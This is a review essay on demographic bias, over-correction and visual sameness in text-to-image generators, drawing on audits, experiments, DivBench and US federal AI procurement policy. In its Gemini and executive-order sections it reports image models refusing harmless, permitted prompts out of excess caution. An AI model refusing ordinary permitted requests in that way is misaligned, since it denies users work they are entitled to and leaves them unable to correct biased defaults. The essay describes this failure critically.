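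The researchers acknowledge a limit to this check. A measure might respond more strongly to smooth skin or good lighting on a white face than on a Black one, and the check wouldn't cancel out that difference. When they also adjusted for perceived age, skin lightness and dozens of other features, at least 77 per cent of the white–Black gap remained on the two main measures, but the gap disappeared on the third. The ordering is well established for automated scores, but the study offers less evidence that people would see gaps of the same size.

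### An experiment on hiring

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether generated faces affect how people judge real ones. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strictly they judged. They then rated 20 more, whose written qualifications were the same for everyone. Twelve of these had the same photographs of real people in every group. The other eight had unedited photographs, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces, depending on the group.

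The real candidates did worse among participants who had seen the AI-generated faces:

| Average for the 12 real candidates | Group that saw unedited faces | Group that saw retouched faces | Group that saw AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Chosen for interview (%) | 77.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

After adjusting for each participant's strictness, the researchers estimated that the AI-generated faces lowered ratings of hireability by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. The odds of an interview fell by 23 per cent, which amounts to roughly one fewer interview for every 20 candidates. All three effects were statistically significant in preplanned tests, although two were only modestly so (P = 0.037).

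The researchers picked the eight AI-generated faces for their high attractiveness ratings, which averaged 5.75, compared with 2.99 for the unedited faces. No generator in the audit averaged more than 5.16, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.71, so ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect.

The experiment also can't show that artificial faces are worse than attractive real ones. Older experiments found that seeing very attractive people makes others look less attractive, and photographs of fashion models might have had the same effect here. The retouched photographs don't rule this out, because the retouching was mild. The AI-generated and unedited sets also had different ethnic mixes. Each participant took part in only one session, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

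### How much harm the evidence supports

Representational harm is the damage a system does when it depicts a group badly or leaves it out. Researchers distinguish it from allocational harm, in which people lose jobs, loans or other opportunities. The first can lead to the second, as in the hiring experiment, where pictures of imaginary people reduced real candidates' chances of an interview. Basu and colleagues also warn that biased pictures can spread bias further when developers use them to train other systems.

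The evidence needed to show representational harm depends on what counts as harm. Some people think it is wrong in itself for a widely used system to draw almost only white people when the prompt is "a person", so for them it is enough to count who appears in the images. Others consider something harmful only if it makes someone's life worse, so they need evidence of how the images affect people.

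The hiring experiment provides such evidence for idealised looks, but it doesn't test under-representation, which the argument for user-side tools relies on. Its participants saw faces from several ethnic groups, and the main result was that they rated the real candidates lower as a whole. Showing users the ethnic make-up of a set of images wouldn't address that problem.

The early audits inferred the effects of exclusion and stereotyping from research on other media. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which repeated exposure to stereotyped pictures predicted discrimination and hostility. Luccioni and colleagues cite work on image search suggesting that biased results can weaken people's sense of belonging. A girl who never sees a female engineer may also be less likely to consider becoming one. None of the audits above measured belonging or ambition among people who had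 seen generated images.

The inference is still reasonable. The hiring experiment gives some reason to think that people can be influenced by pictures they recognise as artificial. When asked whether the eight AI-generated faces were real, a separate group of raters identified them as artificial 79 per cent of the time, yet the faces affected the participants' judgements. It is not yet known whether effects on belonging carry over in the same way.

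Klassert and colleagues found that their models didn't exaggerate gender imbalances relative to German employment statistics, which gives some support to the view that generated pictures are no more skewed than the world. Most of the models drew fewer men in technical jobs than the statistics show. But the models' occupations only roughly matched the official categories, and the finding doesn't cover race. It also depends on the choice of reference population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) proposes a closer comparison, comparing the pictures for an occupation, place or surname with US data for the same one.

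Another reply is that models are improving. *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models became less biased between 2022 and 2024, but its measures track whether a picture contains objects that the prompt didn't mention, such as a tree behind an apple. A model could therefore improve on all these measures while still drawing only white people.

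Perhaps the strongest objection to these audits is that their test prompts are artificial. Few people ask for "someone, photorealistic", and a user who describes a scene in detail may get a different mix of people. The audits show what the systems generate when a prompt doesn't describe the person, but not how often users write such prompts.

Default images serve some users worse than others, which is a harm whether or not pictures change minds. In the study by Basu and colleagues, naming the country in the prompt raised the average rating from 1.94 to 3.43 among people in Greece, but only from 3.35 to 3.54 among people in the United States. An American could get a fairly familiar kitchen by typing "a kitchen", while a Greek user had to know to add the country.

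## Which distribution would be fair, and what over-correction shows

Calling a set of images unfair implies that some other mix would have been fair. Ten images of nurses, nine of them showing women, roughly match US employment figures but are far from an equal split. The mix someone wants a set to have is its target distribution, and many disputes about bias in image generators are about which target to use.

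### Four possible targets

The simplest target is an equal number of pictures for every label on a list. The best argument for it is that a prompt such as "a person" gives no reason to favour any group. The strongest objection is that the result depends on which categories the list's writer chose. *Beyond Overcorrection* sorts people into four racial categories (African, East-Asian, Indian and Western), so an equal split would give each one 25 per cent. Dividing "Western" into European and American would raise their combined share to 40 per cent.

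A second option is to copy the shares in a real population, such as the people who do a job. Anyone can check those shares against public statistics, and the pictures don't mislead viewers about the world. But real shares partly reflect past exclusion, and pictures that repeat them may help preserve that exclusion. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Black people held 12.7 per cent of all jobs in 2025 but only 5.6 per cent of chief executive jobs. A generator that matched the second figure would show a Black person in about one of every 18 pictures of chief executives. Someone also has to choose which population to copy, since nurses in the United States may differ from nurses worldwide.

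Contextual fit means showing whatever the prompt and the facts behind it allow. A competent illustrator does this, drawing any kind of farmer but not a female pope. The main weakness is that context often determines which labels are possible but not what share of the images each should get. The prompt "a nurse" doesn't indicate whether men should appear in half the pictures or an eighth of them. The context also has to be interpreted, usually by a language model that may have stereotypes of its own. In the WORLDVIEW audit, one such model gave an Australian politician a koala.

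Finally, users can choose the shares themselves. Unlike a developer, they know what the pictures are for. However, other people affected by the pictures have no say. An employer could order a brochure in which every manager is a man, which would harm the women who read it.

### The same cases under each target

According to a 2025 government survey cited by USAFacts in *How many nurses are there in the US?*, about 87 per cent of registered nurses in the United States are women. The table applies each target to nurses and three other cases.

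| Case | Equal shares | Population shares | Contextual fit | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse" | 50% men | 13% men (US) | Men and women, in unspecified shares | Mostly men, for a campaign to recruit them |
| "a person", for a worldwide audience | The same share for every group on the list | Each group's share of the world's people | A wide range, perhaps weighted towards the user's country | Whoever the project needs |
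| "a German soldier in 1943" | Half women, and three-quarters not Western | Almost all white men | White men of varied age and rank | Anyone, for example in a satire |
| Only four pictures of a nurse | Two men and two women | Between three and four women | At least one man and one woman, perhaps | Any whole-number split |

The right mix of men and women in images of nurses depends on the purpose. A nursing school that wants more male applicants has good reason to show as many men as women, while a journalist illustrating an article about the workforce has good reason not to.

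A fair distribution for "a person" is harder to choose, because even matching the world's population would serve some users badly. Greece has about 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, so a Greek person would appear roughly once in 800 pictures. That would do little for people in Greece, who Basu and colleagues found rated default pictures as the least like their surroundings. Weighting the pictures towards each user's country would help them, but it would also mean that Americans saw mostly Americans.

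Equal shares work badly for the German soldier. Population shares and contextual fit lead to nearly the same images here, so we can't use this case to choose between them. They do differ in rare instances, such as the legion of a few thousand Indians among the German army's many millions of soldiers. An Indian soldier would be historically possible, but a generator that copied the real shares would almost never draw one, so a user who wanted a picture of that legion would have to ask for it.

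A set of four images can't match some real-world shares exactly. If 87 per cent of nurses are women, a matching set would need 3.48 women. Always showing three women and one man would nearly double men's real share, and always showing four women would remove men entirely. A system could match the real share over many sets by including one man in 52 per cent of them and none in the rest. If it instead drew each nurse at random with an 87 per cent chance of a woman, about 57 per cent of sets would have no men ($0.87^4 \approx 0.57$).

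Random draws don't guarantee equal shares either. A generator that gave each of the four racial categories a 25 per cent chance would show all four in only 9 per cent of sets of four images ($4!/4^4 \approx 0.09$). To do better, it would have to plan the set as a whole. With so few images, asking which labels should appear at all makes more sense than asking for exact shares.

No target is best in every case, but a system could combine them. It could follow the user's explicit requests first, then use context to rule out labels that don't fit. It would still need to choose equal shares, population shares or some compromise for whatever remained open, and people disagree most about that choice.

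### What went wrong with Gemini

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. *Beyond Overcorrection* also mentions female popes. These are examples of over-correction, which means adding demographic variety where the prompt or the historical facts rule it out.

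On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business's *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, gave its explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that the feature used an image model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people.

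Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. In Raghavan's examples, a user who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

Raghavan said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts. Google paused only the generation of pictures of people and planned extensive testing before turning it back on. Raghavan didn't promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

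Google said it wanted images to fit their context, but Gemini added variety without enough regard for context. Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked, so the fault could have been in rewritten prompts, further training or both. The episode is good evidence against diversifying every prompt, but much weaker evidence against diversifying prompts like the one about the dog walker, where the facts don't rule anyone out.

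The refusals were a different kind of failure, because users can't correct a default by naming the attribute they want if the system rejects the request. A tool for setting target shares would have the same problem, since it also depends on the model accepting the request.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Most diversity measures would have given Gemini's images of soldiers a high score, because they score a varied set of soldiers as highly as a varied set of farmers. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduced DivBench, a benchmark that penalises both too little variety and too much.

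It has 60 prompts in three groups of 20. The first group leaves gender and race open, with prompts such as "farmer", "CEO" and "pirate". In the second, gender is fixed by the word itself ("actress"), an institution's rules ("pope") or the historical record ("president of the United States"). In the third, race is fixed, as in "Maasai person" and "samurai". The researchers checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata. For example, they confirmed that every king of France listed in Wikidata was male.

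They made 100 pictures per prompt and used LLaVA, a model that can read images, to label the gender and race of the people shown. Two scores compare these labels with the ones the prompt allows:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels in the pictures}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels the prompt allows}}$$

Low precision indicates over-correction, and low recall indicates missing variety. A third score, F1, combines them:

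$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model draws both male and female popes. Only one of the two genders is correct, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. If it draws only male farmers, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is again 0.67. F1 therefore penalises including a female pope and leaving out female farmers equally. Weighting the two errors equally is a moral judgement, and people who care more about historical accuracy or about inclusion would weight them differently.

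The formulas also seem to count labels, not pictures. If so, one woman among 100 farmers would give the same recall as 50 women. DivBench would then measure coverage, or how many of the relevant labels appear at all, and its scores wouldn't distinguish equal shares from population shares.

The researchers tested nine models, including DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Adobe's Firefly, and several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. Nearly all had high precision, so they rarely added people who didn't fit. Their recall varied widely, and most left out much of the variety that the open prompts allowed. Too little variety was a more common fault in these tests than over-correction, although over-correction attracted the headlines. Firefly had the highest recall and the best F1, despite being more prone to over-correction. DALL-E 3 had the second-best F1, mainly because of its precision.

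### Why rewriting with context did better

The researchers then tried three ways of diversifying the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first was a fixed rule, simplified from an earlier method called FairDiffusion. Whatever the prompt, it pushed each picture towards "male" or "female" with equal probability, and it did the same for race. This suits a prompt like "CEO", but it also pushes about half of the pictures of popes towards "female".

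The other two methods first used Llama 3, a language model, to judge the context. Llama 3 completed a sentence describing the face of, say, a pope, filling in the gender and racial descent. The researchers repeated this several times and took a majority vote, which reduced the effect of odd answers. One method then steered the picture only on the attributes that Llama 3 had left open, while the other wrote Llama 3's answers into the prompt.

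Rewriting the prompt scored highest on precision, recall and F1, ahead of both the unmodified model and Firefly. Steering with context came second on precision and F1 but had lower recall than Firefly. The fixed rule had lower precision than either context-aware method because it inserted people who didn't fit.

Rewriting probably did so well for two reasons. Llama 3 has learned facts about popes and samurai that an image model's text encoder may not capture, and rewriting makes those facts explicit in the prompt. The researchers noticed that image models did better with words like "firewoman", which state the gender, than with words like "pope", which only imply it. A rewritten prompt can state that the pope is a man, so the image model doesn't have to infer it.

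The advantage over fixed rules seems convincing, but 60 short prompts are a limited test. Many of them involve facts that a language model can easily recall, whereas a real prompt may describe an invented country or a modern production of an old play. Some of the benchmark's answers are also doubtful. It lists "Olympic medal winner" and "Roman legionary" among the prompts with a fixed race, but people of every race have won medals, and Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and the Middle East. A system that followed those answers would score well but leave out people who belong in the images.

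### The executive order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its main examples are about images. One unnamed model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. The first example closely matches Gemini, but Trump blamed training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, while Google's Raghavan blamed tuning that didn't allow for exceptions.

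The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accurate answers to factual questions, including historical ones. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompted them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

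Despite its examples, the order covers only models that produce language. Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, extended it to images in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Under the memo's last paragraph, agencies buying image and voice generators must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documentation to request. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

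Agencies have applied the policy in different ways. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that covers AI systems more broadly. Under the clause, a system's default responses must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. Contractors must also test for demographic bias. An image generator that drew almost only white people might fail such a test as easily as one that drew Black Vikings.

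The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, went further at first and then retreated. The news site MeriTalk reported that a draft clause would have let the government run its own tests for ideological content and could have made vendors pay to remove a system that broke the principles. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

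The final version of the clause drops most of the references to "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that the government keeps the right to test language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found that phrase unclear. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to language models and to products in which they are a material feature.

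A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates for the same principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that military buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Much of the policy depends on what vendors disclose, and Hickok (2026) criticised Vought's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

None of these documents sets a target distribution for pictures. The demand for historical accuracy would settle the case of the German soldier, at least if an agency applies it to images, but "a nurse" and "a person" aren't requests for facts. The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as a form of DEI, which implies there is an unmanipulated mix to return to. An image generator has no such neutral starting point, because choices about captions, guidance and tuning all change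 who appears.

### Who should set the target?

The third premise of the argument for user-side tools is that automatic diversification can't determine which variety a given user needs. The Gemini episode supports this less than it seems to, because Gemini's images of soldiers conflicted with a fact that the prompt made relevant, and DivBench suggests that a language model can often supply such facts without the user's help.

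The nurse is a better example for the premise, because historical knowledge can't show whether the nursing school or the journalist is asking. A system could guess from earlier messages or ask, but the information has to come from the user.

Disagreement about the target doesn't mean that users should always decide. People also disagree about what makes an advertisement misleading, and few would conclude that each advertiser should decide. Users have the best claim to choose when the choice mainly affects their own project, as with the colour of a car. Their claim is weaker when a picture represents other people. Even then, a developer in one country isn't obviously a better judge than the user, and a rule that overrides users could lead to refusals like Gemini's.

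A further, practical reply is that many users never change a default. If one user in 20 set a target and everyone made the same number of pictures, the developer's default would still apply to 95 per cent of the pictures.

The developer's choice of default is therefore still a moral choice, even when users can change it, and so is leaving the model as it is. Everyone who accepted the almost entirely white defaults in Balestri's audit got that mix whether or not they wanted it.

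A developer could make the default easier to defend by respecting explicit requests, keeping the facts that a prompt fixes, varying the rest and showing users what share of each group it aims for. Showing the shares resembles the executive order's exception for judgements that the user can readily see. But disclosure wouldn't make the default fair to people who appear in the pictures and never use the tool. And if the developer made every user choose the shares, someone would still have to decide which groups to list.

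## Why sameness matters for creative work

A designer who asks for fifty cars and gets fifty grey saloons has reason to complain about the lack of variety, even though it is unfair to nobody. How much the lack of variety matters depends on the stage of the work.

Early in a project, a designer wants many different possibilities, because the brief is still vague and the best direction may be one nobody has thought of yet. *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* lists habits that can cut this search short, such as sticking to familiar examples and settling on a concept too soon. Once the designer has decided on a small red electric car, the most useful pictures are those closest to that goal, not a wide range of vehicles.

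Designers often want some variety and some sameness. Participants in *Expandora* (2025) struggled to explain in a text prompt which elements to vary, which to keep the same and how much variety they wanted. After exploring, they also wanted help developing an idea into a detailed design.

### Design fixation

Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to examples one has already seen, often without noticing. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team planning green transport for a city. Someone suggests electric buses, and the team discusses electric vehicles for an hour until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

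To see how image generators affect fixation, the researchers asked 60 people with visual design experience to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone had 20 minutes and saw the same example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could use Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney.

Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch. They also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. A participant's variety score depended on how many types they drew, and a sketch's originality on how few other participants drew the same type. The results imply these probabilities that each tool made things worse than working unaided:

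| Effect | Google Images (%) | Midjourney (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More features copied from the example | 98 | 99 |
| Fewer sketches | 98 | 76 |
| Less variety | 92 | 86 |
| Less originality | 80 | 97 |

Midjourney very probably reduced originality, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible. The effect on copying was larger. Their estimates imply that a typical sketch had about 24 per cent of the robot's features when people worked unaided, 33 per cent with Google Images and 35 per cent with Midjourney. The gap between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking at pictures increases copying, but weak evidence that generated pictures increase it more than those from a search engine.

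The participants' prompts probably caused some of the copying. They averaged 3.5 words, and 57 per cent mentioned a robot or chatbot. Of the pictures Midjourney generated from them, 44 per cent showed humanoid robots like the one in the example. The more of the example's features the pictures had, the more of those features participants tended to include in their next sketch (correlation 0.56).

Other participants abandoned the robot but fixated on something else, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess" and then drew several similar faces of women that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Counting robot features does not detect this kind of fixation.

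The experiment also can't show whether more varied pictures would have helped. A direct test would give one group repetitive pictures and another group varied ones from the same generator.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, Lin and Xie (2026) asked 41 second-year design students to sketch chairs unaided, with an image search engine, and with Doubao, an AI system that produces text and pictures. Three experts judged the sketches without knowing which method the students had used. The traditional methods led to better divergent thinking, which means coming up with many different ideas. Yet the students rated the AI higher for helping them explore, so a designer's sense of having explored widely may be unreliable.

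Most of these students had never used AI for design. They also seem to have done the tasks in a fixed order, starting unaided, so they may have used up their best ideas before the AI task. Lin and Xie cite earlier studies in architecture and fashion that found AI tools helpful.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared artists on an online art platform who used AI with similar artists who didn't. A smaller share of the AI users' works was novel, but they produced so many more works that they contributed more novel ones in total. An artist who went from 10 novel works out of 100 to 15 out of 300 would fit this pattern. The researchers found no benefit from AI beyond the extra output.

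### Variety for one person and across a population

A generator could give each user more ideas and still make different users' work more alike. Suppose ten designers sketch five chairs each. If they all draw the same five chairs, each designer has five ideas, but the group also has only five in total. If each draws five versions of a single chair that nobody else thought of, each designer has one idea and the group has ten. Design fixation reduces the variety of one person's ideas, while collective diversity is the variety of ideas across the whole group.

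Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in an experiment with short stories. Some writers worked alone, some could get one idea from an AI model, and others could get up to five. Access to AI ideas made the stories better individually but more similar to one another.

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, measured how much images varied within each person's work and across a group. They asked 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople to write prompts for SDXL-Turbo that would produce pictures as different as possible from four reference pictures. As a group, the artists produced more varied pictures than the laypeople. But an individual artist's pictures varied no more than a layperson's, so the extra variety came from differences between artists.

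The researchers also had the language model GPT-4o write prompts for the same task. On average, its pictures were further from the reference pictures than either group's, but they were less varied than the artists' on both measures. Someone who scored each picture separately would have ranked GPT-4o first and missed the repetition. Everyone used the same generator and the same four seeds, so these differences came from the prompts. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also cites research in which popular prompt templates led to less varied images.

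Designers usually can't see how similar their work is to other people's. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built with Lovable, a tool that turns written instructions into a finished site. Each student worked for a different business and earned marks for original design. In the main analysis, 88 per cent of the sites fell into six visual groups, although other settings gave three to 12 groups. Students with more unusual sites were no more satisfied and felt no more in control than the others.

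The study can't establish that Lovable caused the similarity, because it had no comparison group of sites built without AI, and Boussioux and colleagues cite research showing that websites had been growing more alike since 2007. But it suggests a limit of tools that show users their own sets. If a thousand designers each see a varied set of the same ten chairs, every set will look fine, but the designers may still produce similar work.

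People can recover some of the lost variety by editing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two writing experiments in which AI drafts were strikingly similar, but participants' revisions made the final texts much more varied. Paying AI users for originality instead of quality also clearly increased variety in an experiment with 400 people writing product pitches, but the effect was not significant in one with 200 people writing stories. People who wrote without AI still produced more varied texts on most measures. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that collective diversity is better preserved when people interact with the AI in smaller steps and the AI's behavior is more varied. It isn't clear how far these results apply to images, which are harder to edit by hand.

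### Default images

Unrelated prompts can also produce similar pictures, which Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) call "default images" in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. These typically appear when the model doesn't recognise a word, whereas default outputs such as the male doctor come from words it has learned. In the researchers' example, "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face.

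The researchers wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to understand, including rare names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. In the 520 resulting pictures, they found ten recurring images, such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They used the same seed throughout, which made the repetition easier to see. With different seeds, one prompt produced different default images that shared only some motifs.

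To look for default images in ordinary use, the researchers grouped 757,728 Midjourney pictures by similarity and kept the groups whose prompts were unrelated. These groups contained just under 5 per cent of the pictures. But the researchers had included only pictures made from very short prompts. Longer prompts usually contain words that the model recognises and that determine the picture, so default images are probably rarer in Midjourney's output as a whole.

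A default image can derail a creative session because the user gets a polished picture with no sign that the model failed to interpret the prompt. The user then has to guess whether the wording or the idea was at fault. Someone who wrongly blames the idea may give up on it when different wording would have worked. Simonen and colleagues argue that original prompts are the most likely to trigger default images. This is plausible, but they didn't observe people at work to see how often sessions fail this way.

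The researchers asked 48 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they were with four pictures, given the prompts. A default image averaged 2.4, and a picture that matched its prompt averaged 4.6. For the other two pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word. In one, this removed the leaves and flowers that participants expected, and the picture averaged 2.6. In the other, the nonsense word replaced a raven, but the picture still looked almost as if it could contain one, and it averaged 4.9. Users may therefore not notice that a model has ignored a word if the result looks roughly right.

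Several default images from one prompt could differ in colour, style and subject without showing what the user wanted. Counting labels may not reveal this problem, because the set would still count as varied.

### How ten artists worked around stereotypes

Artists also have trouble with words that the model does recognise. At a 2026 conference on computational creativity, de Groote and Riccio presented *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, a study of ten artists using Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist chose a subject they expected the model to stereotype or censor, described the picture they had in mind, and then tried up to ten times to generate it while thinking aloud.

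One artist asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got anime. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic picture, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another wanted a picture of an ordinary gay man and kept getting muscular, shirtless ones, even after adding "fully clothed" to the prompt. He finally got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter.

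Some artists listed what they didn't want, such as "no glasses" or "no white person", but this often failed. Eisenmann and colleagues had warned their own participants that naming an unwanted thing can make it more likely to appear. Detailed descriptions worked better. An artist who expected the generator to make southern Italy look like Tuscany got a more accurate landscape by describing wind farms, mountains and humid heat.

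Correcting one stereotype sometimes introduced another, an effect de Groote and Riccio call secondary bias. An artist who wanted an image of a tired café owner in Turin found that blonde women still smiled and posed, while Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and focused on their work. When another artist added "Japanese" to a prompt for a female AI researcher, the generator replaced the bright office with one where it was dark outside. The artist connected this change with a stereotype about overwork in Japan.

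The dark office could also be due to chance, since the artist saw only a few pictures and the platform made each one from scratch. Confirming a link would take many pictures from both prompts. The artists chose subjects they expected to cause trouble, so the study shows what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are. It also shows the extra work involved. At least one artist changed his plans before starting. He wanted to depict an Islamic religious figure but avoided the word "prophet" because he feared he would get a caricature.

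### What happens when models prompt each other

The artists could reject pictures that strayed from what they wanted. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when no one is there to reject pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. This cycle ran 100 times.

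The researchers ran 100 very different prompts at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's descriptions, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Even with more randomness, the final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

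The figure of 12 depends partly on the method. The clustering algorithm divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher specifies, and Hintze and colleagues chose the number with a rule of thumb. When they analysed each level of randomness separately, they found up to 20 groups. They had also told LLaVA to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic scenes.

Other pairs of models also converged on a few motifs. Across 16 pairs, the choice of describing model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2 per cent. The drift may therefore depend more on what the descriptions leave out than on the image generator.

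The loop is a poor model of how people use image generators, because a person has a goal and would notice that the prime minister had disappeared. The loop is more relevant to automated systems in which one model revises another's work, though a sensible system would keep checking the results against the original request. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures in a similar loop became alike within a few rounds. This shows that a single run settles quickly, but it doesn't show that different runs end with similar pictures.

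Some drift also occurs when people are involved. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studied 130,882 pictures from 368 competitions on Artbreeder, a site where users rework one another's pictures with AI. Each competition began with a single picture. As it went on, the pictures became less novel and drifted towards the site's dominant portrait style, but competitions with more participants produced more novel pictures. The study had no comparison group working by hand, so it can't separate the influence of the AI from people's habit of copying each other.

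### Creative variety and fair representation

The visual variety that gives designers ideas is separate from how well a set of images represents groups of people. Fifty pictures of cars can offer plenty of ideas through differences in shape, colour and setting, without showing any people. Fifty hospital scenes can vary enough in lighting, angle and activity that an art director looking for a composition might find them excellent, even if the doctor is the same middle-aged white man in every one. Fifty pictures of doctors could match any target distribution for gender and ethnicity but still offer few ideas if the doctors all stand in the same corridor with their arms folded.

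A creative search mainly needs coverage of the possible labels, whereas fairness usually also depends on each label's share of the images. A designer can get the idea of a three-wheeled car from a single example among fifty images. But if only one of fifty doctors is a woman, women make up 2 per cent of the doctors shown, which is far below any plausible target.

Designers also discard most of the pictures they generate. If fifty designers each get a set of pictures of doctors balanced between men and women, and all publish a picture of a man, the public sees only male doctors. A fair set therefore doesn't guarantee fair results. Designers have less reason to correct this imbalance than to correct a dull set of cars, because the harm falls mostly on other people.

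The two aims overlap when a stereotype keeps someone from making the picture they want, as it did for the artist with the café owner. If changing the woman's nationality also changes her expression, the artist loses control of the scene and the picture may repeat a stereotype.

The same controls can serve both creative variety and fair representation. A participant in Michelessa and colleagues' first trial of Varif.ai used it to vary birds and their backgrounds, and another user could use it to vary doctors. But success with birds wouldn't show that users would choose a fair mix of doctors, because someone can be good at finding variety for a project without caring who is missing from it.

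## Ways to make a generator vary its output

Someone who wants a more varied set of pictures can change the prompt, the sampling process or the model itself. Anyone can change a prompt, but changing the sampling or the model usually requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which companies such as OpenAI and Google keep private.

### One prompt for each label

The most direct method is to decide what the set should contain and request each part separately. To get 12 doctors split evenly between light, medium and dark skin, a user would run the prompt "a doctor with light skin" four times, then run the matching prompt for each of the other two labels four times. In general, if $q_i$ is the target share of label $i$ in a set of $N$ pictures, the user runs that label's prompt about $q_i N$ times.

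Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, tested an automated version on 30 occupations. GPT-4o listed demographic groups for each occupation and wrote a prompt for each group, and every group got an equal share of 50 pictures. Software then sorted the faces into light, medium and dark skin. The researchers measured how far the observed shares $p_i$ were from equal thirds:

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

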